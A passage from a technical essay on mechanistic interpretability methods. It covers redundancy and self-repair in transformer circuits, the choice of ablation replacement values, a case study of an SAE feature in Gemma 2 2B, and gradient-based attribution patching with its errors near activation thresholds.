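Here λ is 1 in the unmodified run, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is fully reversed. A negative slope γ means that the unit counteracts the signal and its contribution rises as the signal is withdrawn. The slope reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. This is far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported, probably because swapping a neuron's value reduces the norm of the residual stream less than removing a head does.

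Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is an opposition already present in the unmodified model, which ablation only releases. Their conclusion is convincing for the units they tested. But they studied one task at one token, and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so other models and tasks may still have backups that switch on after ablation. Of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name circuit, seven fit the pattern.

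The difference matters when we look for a feature's causes. Half of the texts in the small model's dataset have u = 1. On those texts, the head that writes 3 − 1.5u contributes 1.5 to z in an ordinary run, so it is a cause of z. Someone who looked only at a prompt with u = 2, where the head writes 0, would miss it. Rushing and Nanda point out that GPT-2's backup heads likewise move names on other texts when nothing has been removed.

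### When two causes were each enough

Redundancy needs a different example. Two heads, G and H, each write 1 unit, and an MLP reads both:

z = 5 × min(g + h, 1)

With both heads present, z is 5. Removing either G or H alone leaves it at 5, and removing both lowers it to 0. Freezing doesn't help here, because no other component changes its output when one head is removed.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Under the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalized in 1973, the break depends on Suzy's throw only if the bottle would have stayed intact without it. Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, and the same reasoning applies to Billy's throw, so neither seems to have caused the break. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*,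 argues that ablation studies have the same problem because they rely on the same counterfactual test. A backup head is closer to preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise. Mueller says that ablation finds the first cause in such cases and misses the second. This is true only if the compensation is partial. If B wrote 5 instead of 3, removing A would leave z at 5 and ablation would miss both.

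Full compensation also means that showing A affects M and M affects z doesn't show that z depends on A. When B writes 5, removing A takes m to 0, and removing M takes z from 5 to 1, but removing A doesn't change z. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is coming. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder.

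The choice of target matters for the same reason. Marks and colleagues' method kept features that affected the model's output, and one of their graphs showed a feature for continuing a sequence with no earlier features leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

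Networks have many components with similar effects, but Mueller concedes that these effects usually add up, so removing any one component makes a measurable difference. In 2024 there was no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A threshold can still turn an additive pair into an overdetermined one. Suppose two heads each directly add 4 to the pre-activation of a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 3. Removing one head lowers the pre-activation from 8 to 4, so the feature stays active. A researcher who removes one head at a time and records only whether the feature is active will find no cause. Recording the pre-activation would show that each head supplied half of it.

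In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections between components in GPT-2 Small into AND gates, where every input is necessary, OR gates, where any input is enough, and ADDER gates, where the inputs add up. Cutting one connection into an OR gate had little effect on the output, whereas cutting one into an AND gate did about as much damage as cutting two. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function. Cutting one connection into a component doesn't change what its other inputs send it, so these results suggest that the inputs were already redundant, not that they compensated for the cut. Later components could still have compensated for part of the loss.

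To find these gates, Chen and colleagues ran two tests. One starts from the normal run and removes a connection. The other starts from a run on an altered prompt and restores a connection to its normal value. Applied to the small examples, with zero as the altered value, the two tests have opposite blind spots:

| Cause tested | Remove it from the normal run | Restore it alone when both causes are missing |
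|---|---|---|
| G (either head is enough) | z stays at 5 | z rises from 0 to 5 |
| w (M needs both u and w) | z falls from 5 to 1 | z stays at 0 |

Using both tests takes about twice as many runs as using one, which is far cheaper than trying every combination of causes.

SAE features may be redundant in the same way. Balcells and colleagues found two layer-1 features about current events and states. When either was active, a layer-2 feature for the word "currently" was almost always active too. This looks like an OR gate, but they didn't remove the two layer-1 features together, and the layer-2 feature can have two sufficient causes only at tokens where both are active.

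Whether redundancy hides a cause can depend on whether we ablate heads or SAE features. If heads G and H write along the same direction, a residual-stream SAE may represent their combined output as one feature. Ablating that feature removes both contributions and lowers z to 0, while ablating either head alone leaves z unchanged. If an SAE instead splits one direction among several features, ablating a single feature can miss a cause that ablating a head would reveal.

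### Adding a feature instead of removing it

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant persona and the characters it plays. They decided against ablation, partly because of split features. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behavior they already associated with it. They suggest that other features may have carried the same information, or that the model may have derived the behavior again from features at other tokens.

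They used steering instead. At every token, they added or subtracted a feature's decoder direction, scaled to twice the feature's peak activation, and checked whether the text changed consistently. They argue that redundancy doesn't invalidate this test because steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

But steering shows what effect a feature can have, which may not be the effect it had on the original prompt. Adding 3 units to B's output on that prompt raises z from 5 to 8, although B contributed nothing to the 5. Steering can also miss a component's effect when another component is redundant with it. If we triple G's output, z stays at 5 because the MLP has already reached its maximum. Adding G's signal would be informative only on a text where both heads are inactive. It would then show that G is sufficient to activate z on that text, but not what activated z on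 the original one.

A large push can also have effects that have little to do with the feature. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the same consistency test as the real features. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about any single feature. But the random directions' effects were mostly incoherent, and none brought out the assistant persona, so the control supports the more specific findings.

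### Removing several components together

Ablating components together answers the original question more directly. Removing both G and H lowers z by 100%, but removing either one alone does not. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

It is difficult to know which components to remove together. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and the number keeps growing rapidly as more heads are added to each set. The problem is worse for features. If 600 are active at one token across all layers, they form 179,700 pairs, and including other tokens adds more.

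Gong and colleagues avoid most of this by starting from a set of components that the researcher already suspects. They measure each remaining component's ablation effect twice, once with the suspected set present and once with it removed, and rank components by how much the effect grows. In the small model, with A as the suspected set, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 3 units and lowers M's from 4 to 0. For the 141 heads left after removing the name movers, the search takes 284 evaluations.

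Given a random pair of one known backup head and one other head, this ranking put the backup first about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads, matched for their effect on the output, were removed instead, the ranking did slightly worse than chance, at about 40%, so damage of similar size was not enough to produce the result. Freezing normalization raised the original 94% to 98%, so rescaling did not produce it either. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

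Removing the starting set does not have to change z on its own. If an attribution graph lists G among the inputs to z, a researcher can remove G, see no change in z, and keep G removed while testing the other inputs. Removing H then lowers z from 5 to 0.

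## What is put in place of the removed output

For almost every number from the small model so far, including those for G and H, removing a component meant setting its output to zero. But a real component may never output a zero vector on any text. A researcher could instead insert the component's average output, or its output on another prompt, and the target feature might then change by a different amount. Inferring that a component causes a feature because the feature drops assumes that the inserted value represents the component's absence, and for some components it is unclear which value would.

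### Four replacements

Let o(x) be the component's output on the text x that we are studying. The main choices are:

- Zero ablation inserts 0. It compares the normal run with one in which the component writes nothing.
- Mean ablation inserts the average of o over a dataset. It compares what the component writes on x with what it writes on average.
- Resample ablation inserts o(x′), the output on another text x′. It compares x with x′, but only as far as this component is concerned.
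- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, inserts the single constant that changes the model's results least on average over a dataset. It compares the normal run with the best that the model can do when the component's output carries no information about the text.

Li and Janson measure the change in the model's predictions. For a target feature, one could instead measure the average squared change in its activation, as in the table below.

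In the small model (without the backup head B), A's average output is u = 1.5 and w = 3, because u is 1 on half of the texts and 2 on the rest. M writes 2 when u = 1 and 4 when u = 2, so its average is 3. The table shows how far z falls on the prompt with u = 2 when later layers run again.

| Replaced | Zero | Mean | Resample from a text with u = 1 | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of A | 100% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
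| All of M | 80% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Feature w | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mean-ablating A, for example, gives m = 2·ReLU(1.5 + 3 − 3) = 3 and z = 0.75 + 3 = 3.75, which is 25% below 5.

A has a larger effect than M whichever replacement we use, but the effect of w falls from equal to M's to zero. Both results for w are correct. Although z needs w, w never varies, so it explains none of the variation in z, which is 5 on this prompt and 2.5 on the texts with u = 1.

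The result of resampling depends on which text we draw. If the other text also has u = 2, resampling A changes nothing, so over many random draws the average fall is 25%, the same as under mean ablation. The two methods would differ if u were 2 on half of the texts and −2 on the other half. Mean ablation would then insert u = 0, which no text produces, leaving M at its threshold and taking z to 0. Resampling would leave z at 5 half of the time and take it to 0 the other half, for an average fall of 50%. The optimal constant would be u = 1, which gives z = 2.5, halfway between the two values that z takes in this dataset. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant for squared error if everything after the component is linear. In the original dataset, both values of u put M above its threshold, where it is linear, so the mean and optimal columns of the table match.

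The mean also depends on which texts we average over. If we use only texts with u = 2, the mean equals A's output on our prompt, so substituting it doesn't lower z. Conmy doesn't think zero ablation is a great baseline for judging SAEs, but grants that it is easier to explain than mean ablation, which also requires saying where the mean comes from.

A mean can put back the information it is meant to remove. Li and Janson average separately at each token position. When prompts differ in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone, so they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they zero a component, they leave the marker at the start of each text untouched. They treat it as part of the architecture because its value never varies and heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal.

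### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish between replacements that delete information later layers needed and replacements that insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, its best prediction would give each label a probability of 50%. If we instead insert the component's output from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%. Both interventions remove the original information, but the second does far more damage. An inserted value can also contradict what the other components write, and later layers may then respond in ways that training did not shape.

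Replacing a component's output does damage through deletion, which removes the information the output carried, and through spoofing, which adds misleading information. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least damage, which keeps spoofing as low as possible for a replacement that ignores the text. A random replacement can't do better on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean output and improve the constant by gradient descent.

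They tested all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the inserted value. These percentages compare each method only with optimal ablation. The usual methods differed less from one another, with average damage of 0.058 for zero ablation, 0.056 for resampling and 0.041 for mean ablation.

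The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. A search using zero ablation would have picked out noticeably different components.

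Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. If a component always writes strong and exact information, replacing its output with any constant gives later layers wrong information. A fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity, but the amount of redundancy found in GPT-2 weakens that argument.

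### Feature F15289 in Gemma 2 2B

These results concern a model's predictions, but the same problem can arise with an SAE feature. In May 2026, an independent researcher had partly drafted an account of how one attention head drives one feature, but abandoned it after trying a second replacement for the head's output. The SAE, which sohumsen documents in *SAE*, reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A TopK rule keeps 100 of its 16,384 features at each token, and it explains 85% of the variance in the activations.

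The researcher was looking for features involved in induction, the copying behavior described earlier. Each of the 2,000 test sequences, or probes, had a random prefix, two tokens A and B, a short gap, and A again, after which the model should predict B. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the model predicted B on about 58% of the probes. The researcher scored each feature by its average activation on the probes minus its average on matched controls. Feature 15,289 (F15289) scored highest. A language model labeled it as a detector for the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, which fits ordinary texts on which it fires, such as "Tier 3 and Tier 4 merchants".

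The next step was to ablate the heads of layer 12 one at a time and record the change in F15289:

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Replacing head outputs with zeros made head 3 look like the cause, and its confidence interval didn't overlap with head 6's. When the outputs were replaced with means instead, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14%, and ablating head 3 slightly raised it.

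Head 6 affected the model's accuracy on the copying task more than any other head in the layer. It also had a more stable effect on another feature, F14740, which seems to fire inside parallel or repeated phrasing. Ablating head 6 lowered F14740 by about 30% with either replacement.

The researcher trained three SAEs from different random starts. The features' index numbers differed, but each SAE had a feature labeled "second occurrence" among its five highest-scoring features. Removing the 50 highest-scoring features together lowered copying accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points. The researcher reports that the qualitative finding held for all three SAEs, but gives figures comparing zeros and means for only one. The researcher did not test resampling, but expected its result to fall between those for zeros and means.

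The code published with the result doesn't make clear how the mean ablation worked. It attaches a function to the output of the attention layer and overwrites one head's entry in an array with four indices: text, token, head and coordinate. The snippet appears to use the TransformerLens library. In *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, part of that library's source code, the attention layer's output is a residual-stream vector, which has no index for heads, and the separate head outputs have a different name. As printed, the function should therefore stop with an error. It may be a simplified version of code that worked, so this is no reason to reject the numbers, but it leaves some doubt about what produced them. The snippet also seems to write one average vector per head at every token, including the first, whereas Li and Janson use a separate average for each position.

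### Why zeros and means disagreed

The researcher's explanation is that heads never output exactly zero during training, so a zero puts the model in a state it wasn't trained on and has unpredictable effects on later computations, whereas the mean is a familiar value. This may be part of the answer, but a head may never output its exact mean either. Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to an internal component creates a combination of values that never occurs when the model runs normally, because the components' values almost determine one another. There is also little later computation to disrupt, since head 3 and the SAE are in the same layer, with only that layer's MLP and some normalization between them. The other heads in layer 12 run in parallel with head 3, so they can't compensate for its removal.

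A constant offset would explain the result more simply. Suppose head 3 writes much the same vector on most tokens, and F15289's encoder gives that vector a positive score. Zero ablation would then remove the offset, while mean ablation would keep it. The same thing happens with w, where the results of zero and mean ablation differ by 80 percentage points although M does nothing unusual.

If we assume the effects are direct and additive, we can estimate the offset. Zeroing head 3 lowers F15289 by 57%, so the head supplies 57% of F15289's activation on the probes. Inserting the average raises the feature by 7%, so the average output must supply 64%. If the average covers all tokens, as the snippet suggests, head 3 writes at least as much towards F15289 on a typical token as it does where a word is repeated. F15289 would then depend on head 3 to reach its normal strength, but head 3 wouldn't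 be what detects the repetition. For head 6 and F14740, zeros and means have the same effect, so head 6's average output supplies almost none of F14740's activation, and the head must write towards that feature mainly where the feature fires.

The mean result would be much less informative if the average came only from the tokens where the researcher measured F15289. Inserting that average would raise the head's contribution on some probes and lower it on others, and these changes would average to zero across the probes, whatever the head does. Every probe contains a repetition, so the average would include anything head 3 writes in response to repetition. Using only these tokens would be the same mistake as averaging A only over texts with u = 2. Taking the average from the matched controls would avoid it.

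The TopK rule may have widened the gap, if zeroing head 3 pushed F15289 out of the top 100 on some probes. But zeros must still have changed the scores differently than means did, so the other explanations are still needed. Gemma 2's normalization of the attention output could also have contributed, because zeroing a head with a large constant output would rescale the other seven heads much more than inserting its average would.

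A constant offset seems the most likely explanation. This would be easy to check without ablation by comparing head 3's average direct contribution to F15289 on the probes with its average on the controls. If the two averages are similar, head 3 supplies an offset.

The researcher concluded that the simple circuit no longer held up and that nothing principled favored the zero result. The first conclusion is right if the circuit was supposed to explain how the feature detects repetition. But, as with w, the two results don't conflict. They also don't rule out a head that drives F15289, because the researcher tested only layer 12, and the 96 heads in earlier layers also write to the stream that this SAE reads.

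### Circuits that work with only one replacement

The choice matters even more when researchers replace many outputs at once. They do this to test a circuit, a set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough for some behavior, by keeping the circuit and replacing everything outside it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zeros with means as replacements. With zeros, the circuit needed more components to perform well, probably because zeros also remove constant outputs that are unrelated to the task but that later components rely on.

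Li and Janson looked for the best circuits of 1,000 connections on the GPT-2 name task. When they replaced the other connections with optimal constants, the remaining error was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand looked nearly as good as possible with optimal constants, but poor with the other replacements Li and Janson tried. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. With the other replacements, a search found circuits that had fewer connections and 84–85% less error.

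The method in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) removes a model's least important connections in rounds. After each round, it trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. In place of its original value, each removed connection carries the value from a matched prompt with a different correct answer. Senthil Kumar chose these values over zeros because a drop in accuracy with zeros might only reflect unfamiliar input.

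One task is to complete the documentation of a Python function with the right argument name out of four. With values from the matched prompt, the final circuits for the three models below score between 0.97 and 1.00. Senthil Kumar also tested circuits for this task with means:

| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
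| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

Guessing would score 0.25, so a score of 0.00 suggests that the means pushed the models towards wrong answers, as in spoofing, and didn't just remove information. The additional training isn't the only cause, because circuits from the unmodified models were similarly fragile when they left out a comparable share of connections. Those that still worked after a change of replacement generally kept most of the model. Three circuits are too few to establish a trend, but the one that still worked also kept the largest share of its model's connections. Replacing a single head is less risky than replacing 98% of a model, although F15289 shows that a single head can be enough to reverse a result.

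### Which replacement suits which question

*transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post about circuit tests, argues that neither means nor resampling is clearly correct in many cases, even though the choice can change the outcome dramatically. A reader replied that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough, and that zeros are right for asking how to reproduce a behavior from scratch. The reply seems mostly right for target features, where much of the disagreement comes from asking "what caused this feature?" without specifying the alternative.

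Zero ablation is suited to finding everything the target feature needs in order to fire, including inputs that are the same on every prompt. If every prompt in a dataset is Python code, a feature that marks text as Python will count as a cause under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Whether it should count depends on whether the goal is to rebuild the mechanism or to explain why the target feature fires on one piece of code and not another.

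Zero is also a more natural value for an SAE feature, which is usually inactive, than for a head or an MLP. A feature that fires with strength 5 on one token in a thousand has a mean of 0.005, so replacing it with zero or with its mean gives nearly the same result. The results differ for features that are active on nearly every token, like w. For heads and MLPs, zero would be a safer choice in a model trained with dropout, since later layers would have learned to treat it as a missing value. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the model to spread its computation over redundant components, which makes causes harder to locate.

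Replacing a component's output with its mean over a dataset is a good way to find which components make a feature vary across that dataset. The dataset should include texts on which the feature is inactive, or the mean will contain the signal that the researcher wants to remove.

Resampling is the better choice for asking why a feature fires on one text and not on another. Each inserted value is one the component actually produces, although it may conflict with the rest of the text it is inserted into. A matched text gives a clearer answer than a random one, which differs from the original in many ways. For example, to study how GPT-2 continues "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change the first year so that it ends in 01, which makes every two-digit continuation other than 00 or 01 a later year. A component that responds only to what the two prompts share will seem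 to have no effect, because its output stays the same. For F15289, one could test directly whether head 3 responds to the repetition by changing the final A to a token that hasn't appeared before and using head 3's output from the changed text.

Optimal ablation is suited to measuring how much a feature depends on the information in a component's output, while keeping damage from the replacement itself as small as possible. The constant has to be refitted for each component and dataset. Like the mean, it keeps constant offsets, so optimal ablation would give w no credit and probably very little to head 3.

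## Estimating effects with gradients, and features near their threshold

Every component needs its own run of the model, whichever replacement value a researcher chooses. This is manageable for 208 attention heads, but hundreds of upstream features can be active at one token, and a prompt can have thousands of tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. The estimates can be wrong, so the premise that the change in the target was measured correctly may not hold. It also matters whether researchers record a feature's activation or its pre-activation, because the activation can drop to zero when the pre-activation has barely changed.

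### Attribution patching

Let p be the target feature's pre-activation, o a component's output in the unmodified run, and o′ the value that would replace it. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the replacement as

p′ − p ≈ g · (o′ − o)

where g is the gradient of p with respect to o. Two ordinary runs supply o and o′ for every component in the model, and one backward pass from p supplies every g. With zeros as the replacement, a single ordinary run is enough. The cost hardly grows with the number of components.

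The backward pass determines which effect the formula estimates. If it skips all later attention and MLP layers, g is the target's encoder vector e, and with a zero replacement the formula gives −e · o, the loss of the component's direct contribution. If the backward pass goes through the later layers, the formula estimates the total effect with everything recomputed.

In the small model, m = 2·ReLU(u + w − 3) and z = ReLU(0.5u + m). Near u = 2 and w = 3, each unit of w adds 2 to z, and each unit of u adds 2.5.

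| Removed | Estimated fall in z | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 4 |
| u | 5 | 5 |
| w | 6 | 4 |
| All of A | 11 | 5 |

The estimate for w is too high because M switches off once w drops to 1, and the gradient at w = 3 does not reflect this. The estimate for A is even worse because it counts the loss of m twice.

Gradients can also underestimate an effect. In the example of two redundant heads, z = 5 × min(g + h, 1) and both outputs are 1, so a small change in either output doesn't change z. The gradients are therefore zero, and attribution patching predicts that removing both heads does nothing, but removing them lowers z from 5 to 0.

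The method is most accurate for small changes. Replacing A's output with its average lowers u by 0.5 and doesn't change w, and the estimated fall of 1.25 is exactly right.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients correct for thresholds by averaging the gradient along the way from the replacement value to the original one:

p′ − p ≈ (average of g at points between o′ and o) · (o′ − o)

The gradient is 0 from w = 0 to w = 1, then 2 from w = 1 to w = 3, so its average is 4/3. Multiplying this by the 3 units removed gives the true fall of 4.

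Software has to approximate the average with a limited number of points. Marks and colleagues use ten, starting at the replacement value and stopping one step short of the original. For w, these are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. M is on at six of them, which gives an estimate of 3.6. More points would bring the estimate closer to 4, but each one requires another forward and backward pass. Components at different depths also need separate passes, because changing an earlier component changes the later ones.

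The result depends on whether other components move at the same time. Suppose u and w go from 0 to their original values together. M then switches on 60% of the way along, and the estimates become

u: 2 × (0.5 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.6

w: 3 × (0.4 × 2) = 2.4

These add up to 5, the full value of z. The same calculation assigns 2.5 to each of the two redundant heads, although removing either one alone has no effect.

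The sum is exact whenever the components that change form a complete cut, a set that every route to the target crosses exactly once. The pair u and w is a complete cut, but A and M are not, because the route from A through M crosses the set twice. In a real model, the heads and MLP of one layer are not a complete cut, since the residual stream carries information past them. The features of a residual-stream SAE form a complete cut if we include all of them at every token, along with the constant and the reconstruction error. The decomposition then shows how much of the target's score came through the error.

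However, a share of the credit is not a prediction of an experiment's result. For example, w's share of 2.4 would be a poor guide to an experiment that removes w and lowers z by 4. The shares also depend on the starting values and on the path taken from them.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build the verb-agreement graphs mentioned earlier. For a pair of sentences with a singular and a plural subject, their procedure works as follows:

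1. Run the model on both sentences, and record every SAE feature and every reconstruction error at each token.
2. Run a backward pass from the difference between the two verbs' log-probabilities.
3. Estimate the effect of changing each feature or error to its value in the other sentence, average over many sentence pairs, and keep those above a cutoff.
4. Estimate the connections between them in the same way.

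Software normally computes the error as ε = x − x̂, so changing a feature's activation changes x̂ and ε by opposite amounts and leaves x the same. Every feature would then have a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant when they calculate the features' gradients, which matches a feature ablation that leaves the error in place. They then use the ordinary gradient for everything further upstream, because changes there do affect the error.

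For a connection from feature s to feature t, the estimate is

(gradient of the output with respect to t) × (gradient of t with respect to s) × (change in s)

with all features and errors between s and t frozen. The result is in units of the model's output, so a connection can be weak because s hardly affects t or because t hardly affects the output. To find the causes of t itself, one would drop the first factor.

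They compared the estimates with the effects of real interventions on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients gave much closer estimates there, so they used that method for the final graphs. This matters when tracing a feature back to its origins, because the trace ends in the early layers, where attribution patching was least accurate.

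About 100 features and errors accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on the task, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Accounting for half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. The test left out the first third of each graph because early features respond to specific words, and the test sentences used different words. The comparison somewhat favors features and errors over neurons, because a single error can carry a whole vector of information.

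### Linearizing an MLP

A gradient can also turn a feature that reads an MLP's output into a direction at the MLP's input. Researchers used this in 2024 to trace SAE features in models with one or two layers. If e is the target's encoder vector and J is the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs, then the direction is

g = Jᵀe

One can now take dot products of g with the outputs of earlier components, as with e for direct contributions. In the small model, m rises by 2 for each unit of u or w, so u gets 2 × 2 = 4 and w gets 2 × 3 = 6. These add up to 10, and M's constant of −6 brings the total to 4, the actual value of m.

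The direction g is specific to one text. Where u + w is below 3, M is off and g is zero. If a feature fires strongly on many texts and the directions from those texts agree, their average is a reasonable summary of what the MLP responds to. Linearization generally agreed well with ablation on texts where the feature fired strongly, but it worked badly on texts where the feature was weak or absent.

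When a gradient passes through normalization, the contributions add up to zero no matter how active the feature is. This is because dividing a vector by its size gives the same result however long the vector is, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector. With RMSNorm in front of z's encoder, as in the earlier example, z is 1.61 and the contributions are 0.10 for u, −0.50 for w and 0.40 for m. These are sensible estimates of what small changes would do, but they don't divide up the 1.61 the way contributions computed with a frozen divisor do.

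### Ranking attention heads for a spatial feature

Attribution patching works well for finding which of a model's heads drive a single feature. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in LLaVA-More, which joins an image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to learn how a model trained on text comes to represent where things are in a picture.

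They started from SAEs trained on the original language model and continued training them on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 questions about images. They looked for features that responded to images and whose decoder directions had rotated strongly. They kept those that fired more often on questions about position, then discarded any that stopped firing when a neutral prompt replaced the question, to remove features that respond only to words such as "left" or "behind".

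They then used attribution patching to trace what activates the remaining features, and reported that a small set of heads in the middle layers drives them. The same heads recur across related prompts and often attend to relevant parts of the image. This makes the ranking more plausible but doesn't measure the error of the estimates. In the small model, for example, the gradient for w is the same on every text with u = 2, yet its estimate is 50% too high on all of them. One could check the estimates directly by ablating the highest-ranked heads and some lower-ranked ones, then comparing the feature's actual change with the estimate.

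Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended the search to two more model families and to features for reading text in images and for unsafe requests. They also used attribution patching to locate heads. Ablating a top spatial feature's direction from every attention output, MLP output and residual stream at the text tokens lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10.1%, 12.3% and 14.6% in the three models, while accuracy on general questions about images barely changed. These results make the features worth explaining, but they are not evidence about the heads that activate them.

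The SAEs for LLaVA-More use TopK, with 50 active features per token, so a head can affect the target feature by strengthening or weakening the features that compete with it for those 50 places. A gradient of the target's score doesn't capture this effect.

### Gradients compared with correlations

Attribution patching is an approximation, but other methods that take little compute can be far worse. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared attribution patching with methods that select features by how their activations vary with the model's output across prompts. They used eleven tasks and four combinations of model and SAE from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured effects on the log-probability of the answer rather than on the activation of another feature.

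For each feature, they fitted a linear probe (a regression of the output on the feature's activation) and used it to predict the effect of an ablation. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. Ablating sets of features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation or by probe.

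Oddly, the probes did worse than chance, possibly in part because they read only the last token. If a feature fires only on earlier tokens, such a probe predicts no change, so it can't match the direction of a real effect. The gap might be smaller for a probe that read every token. Getting the direction right is also a modest standard, since an estimated fall of 6 meets it when the true fall is 4.

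Guo and colleagues also prove a more general point, which the small model illustrates. In its dataset, w is always 3, and z is 2.5 when u = 1 and 5 when u = 2. A different model that did not use w and computed z = 2.5u would produce the same data. Removing w would lower z by 80% in the first model but leave it unchanged in the second, so no statistic based on these activations could predict this effect. A gradient can distinguish the two models because it comes from the model's own computation. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most eleven, and most of a typical steering vector pointed in directions along which the group's activations never varied.

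One of their examples shows how misleading the rankings can be. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results. They chose the example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

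These findings give qualified support for using gradients to shortlist causes of a target feature. Unlike the model's output, an SAE feature's activation may not change smoothly as the model's activations change, because the SAE applies a selection rule to the feature's score before producing the activation.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

Li studied what this does to gradient estimates when the downstream SAE uses TopK. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest scores, and an upstream ablation changes three features slightly:

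| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| b | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 |
| c | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

No score moved by more than 0.03, but b switched off and c switched on. An attribution graph that includes only the features active before the intervention would predict 0.97 for b and leave out c.

Li defines a feature's margin as how far its score must move to change whether the feature is selected. Here b's margin is only 0.02. Small margins are normal. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models, Li removed each active upstream feature in turn at 512 tokens. Removing a feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and reducing it by only a tenth did so in 19–25%.

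When the set changed, the features that entered or left it also accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the activations. Such a feature's activation typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score.

Li's proposed remedy, the margin graph, starts from the same gradients. It adds the predicted change to each downstream feature's score, whether or not the feature is active, and then reapplies the TopK rule. A standard graph keeps the original selection. The table compares the median errors of the two graphs, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

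| SAEs (layers) | Standard, feature removed | Margin, feature removed | Standard, feature reduced by 10% | Margin, feature reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (1 to 2) | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M (3 to 4) | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
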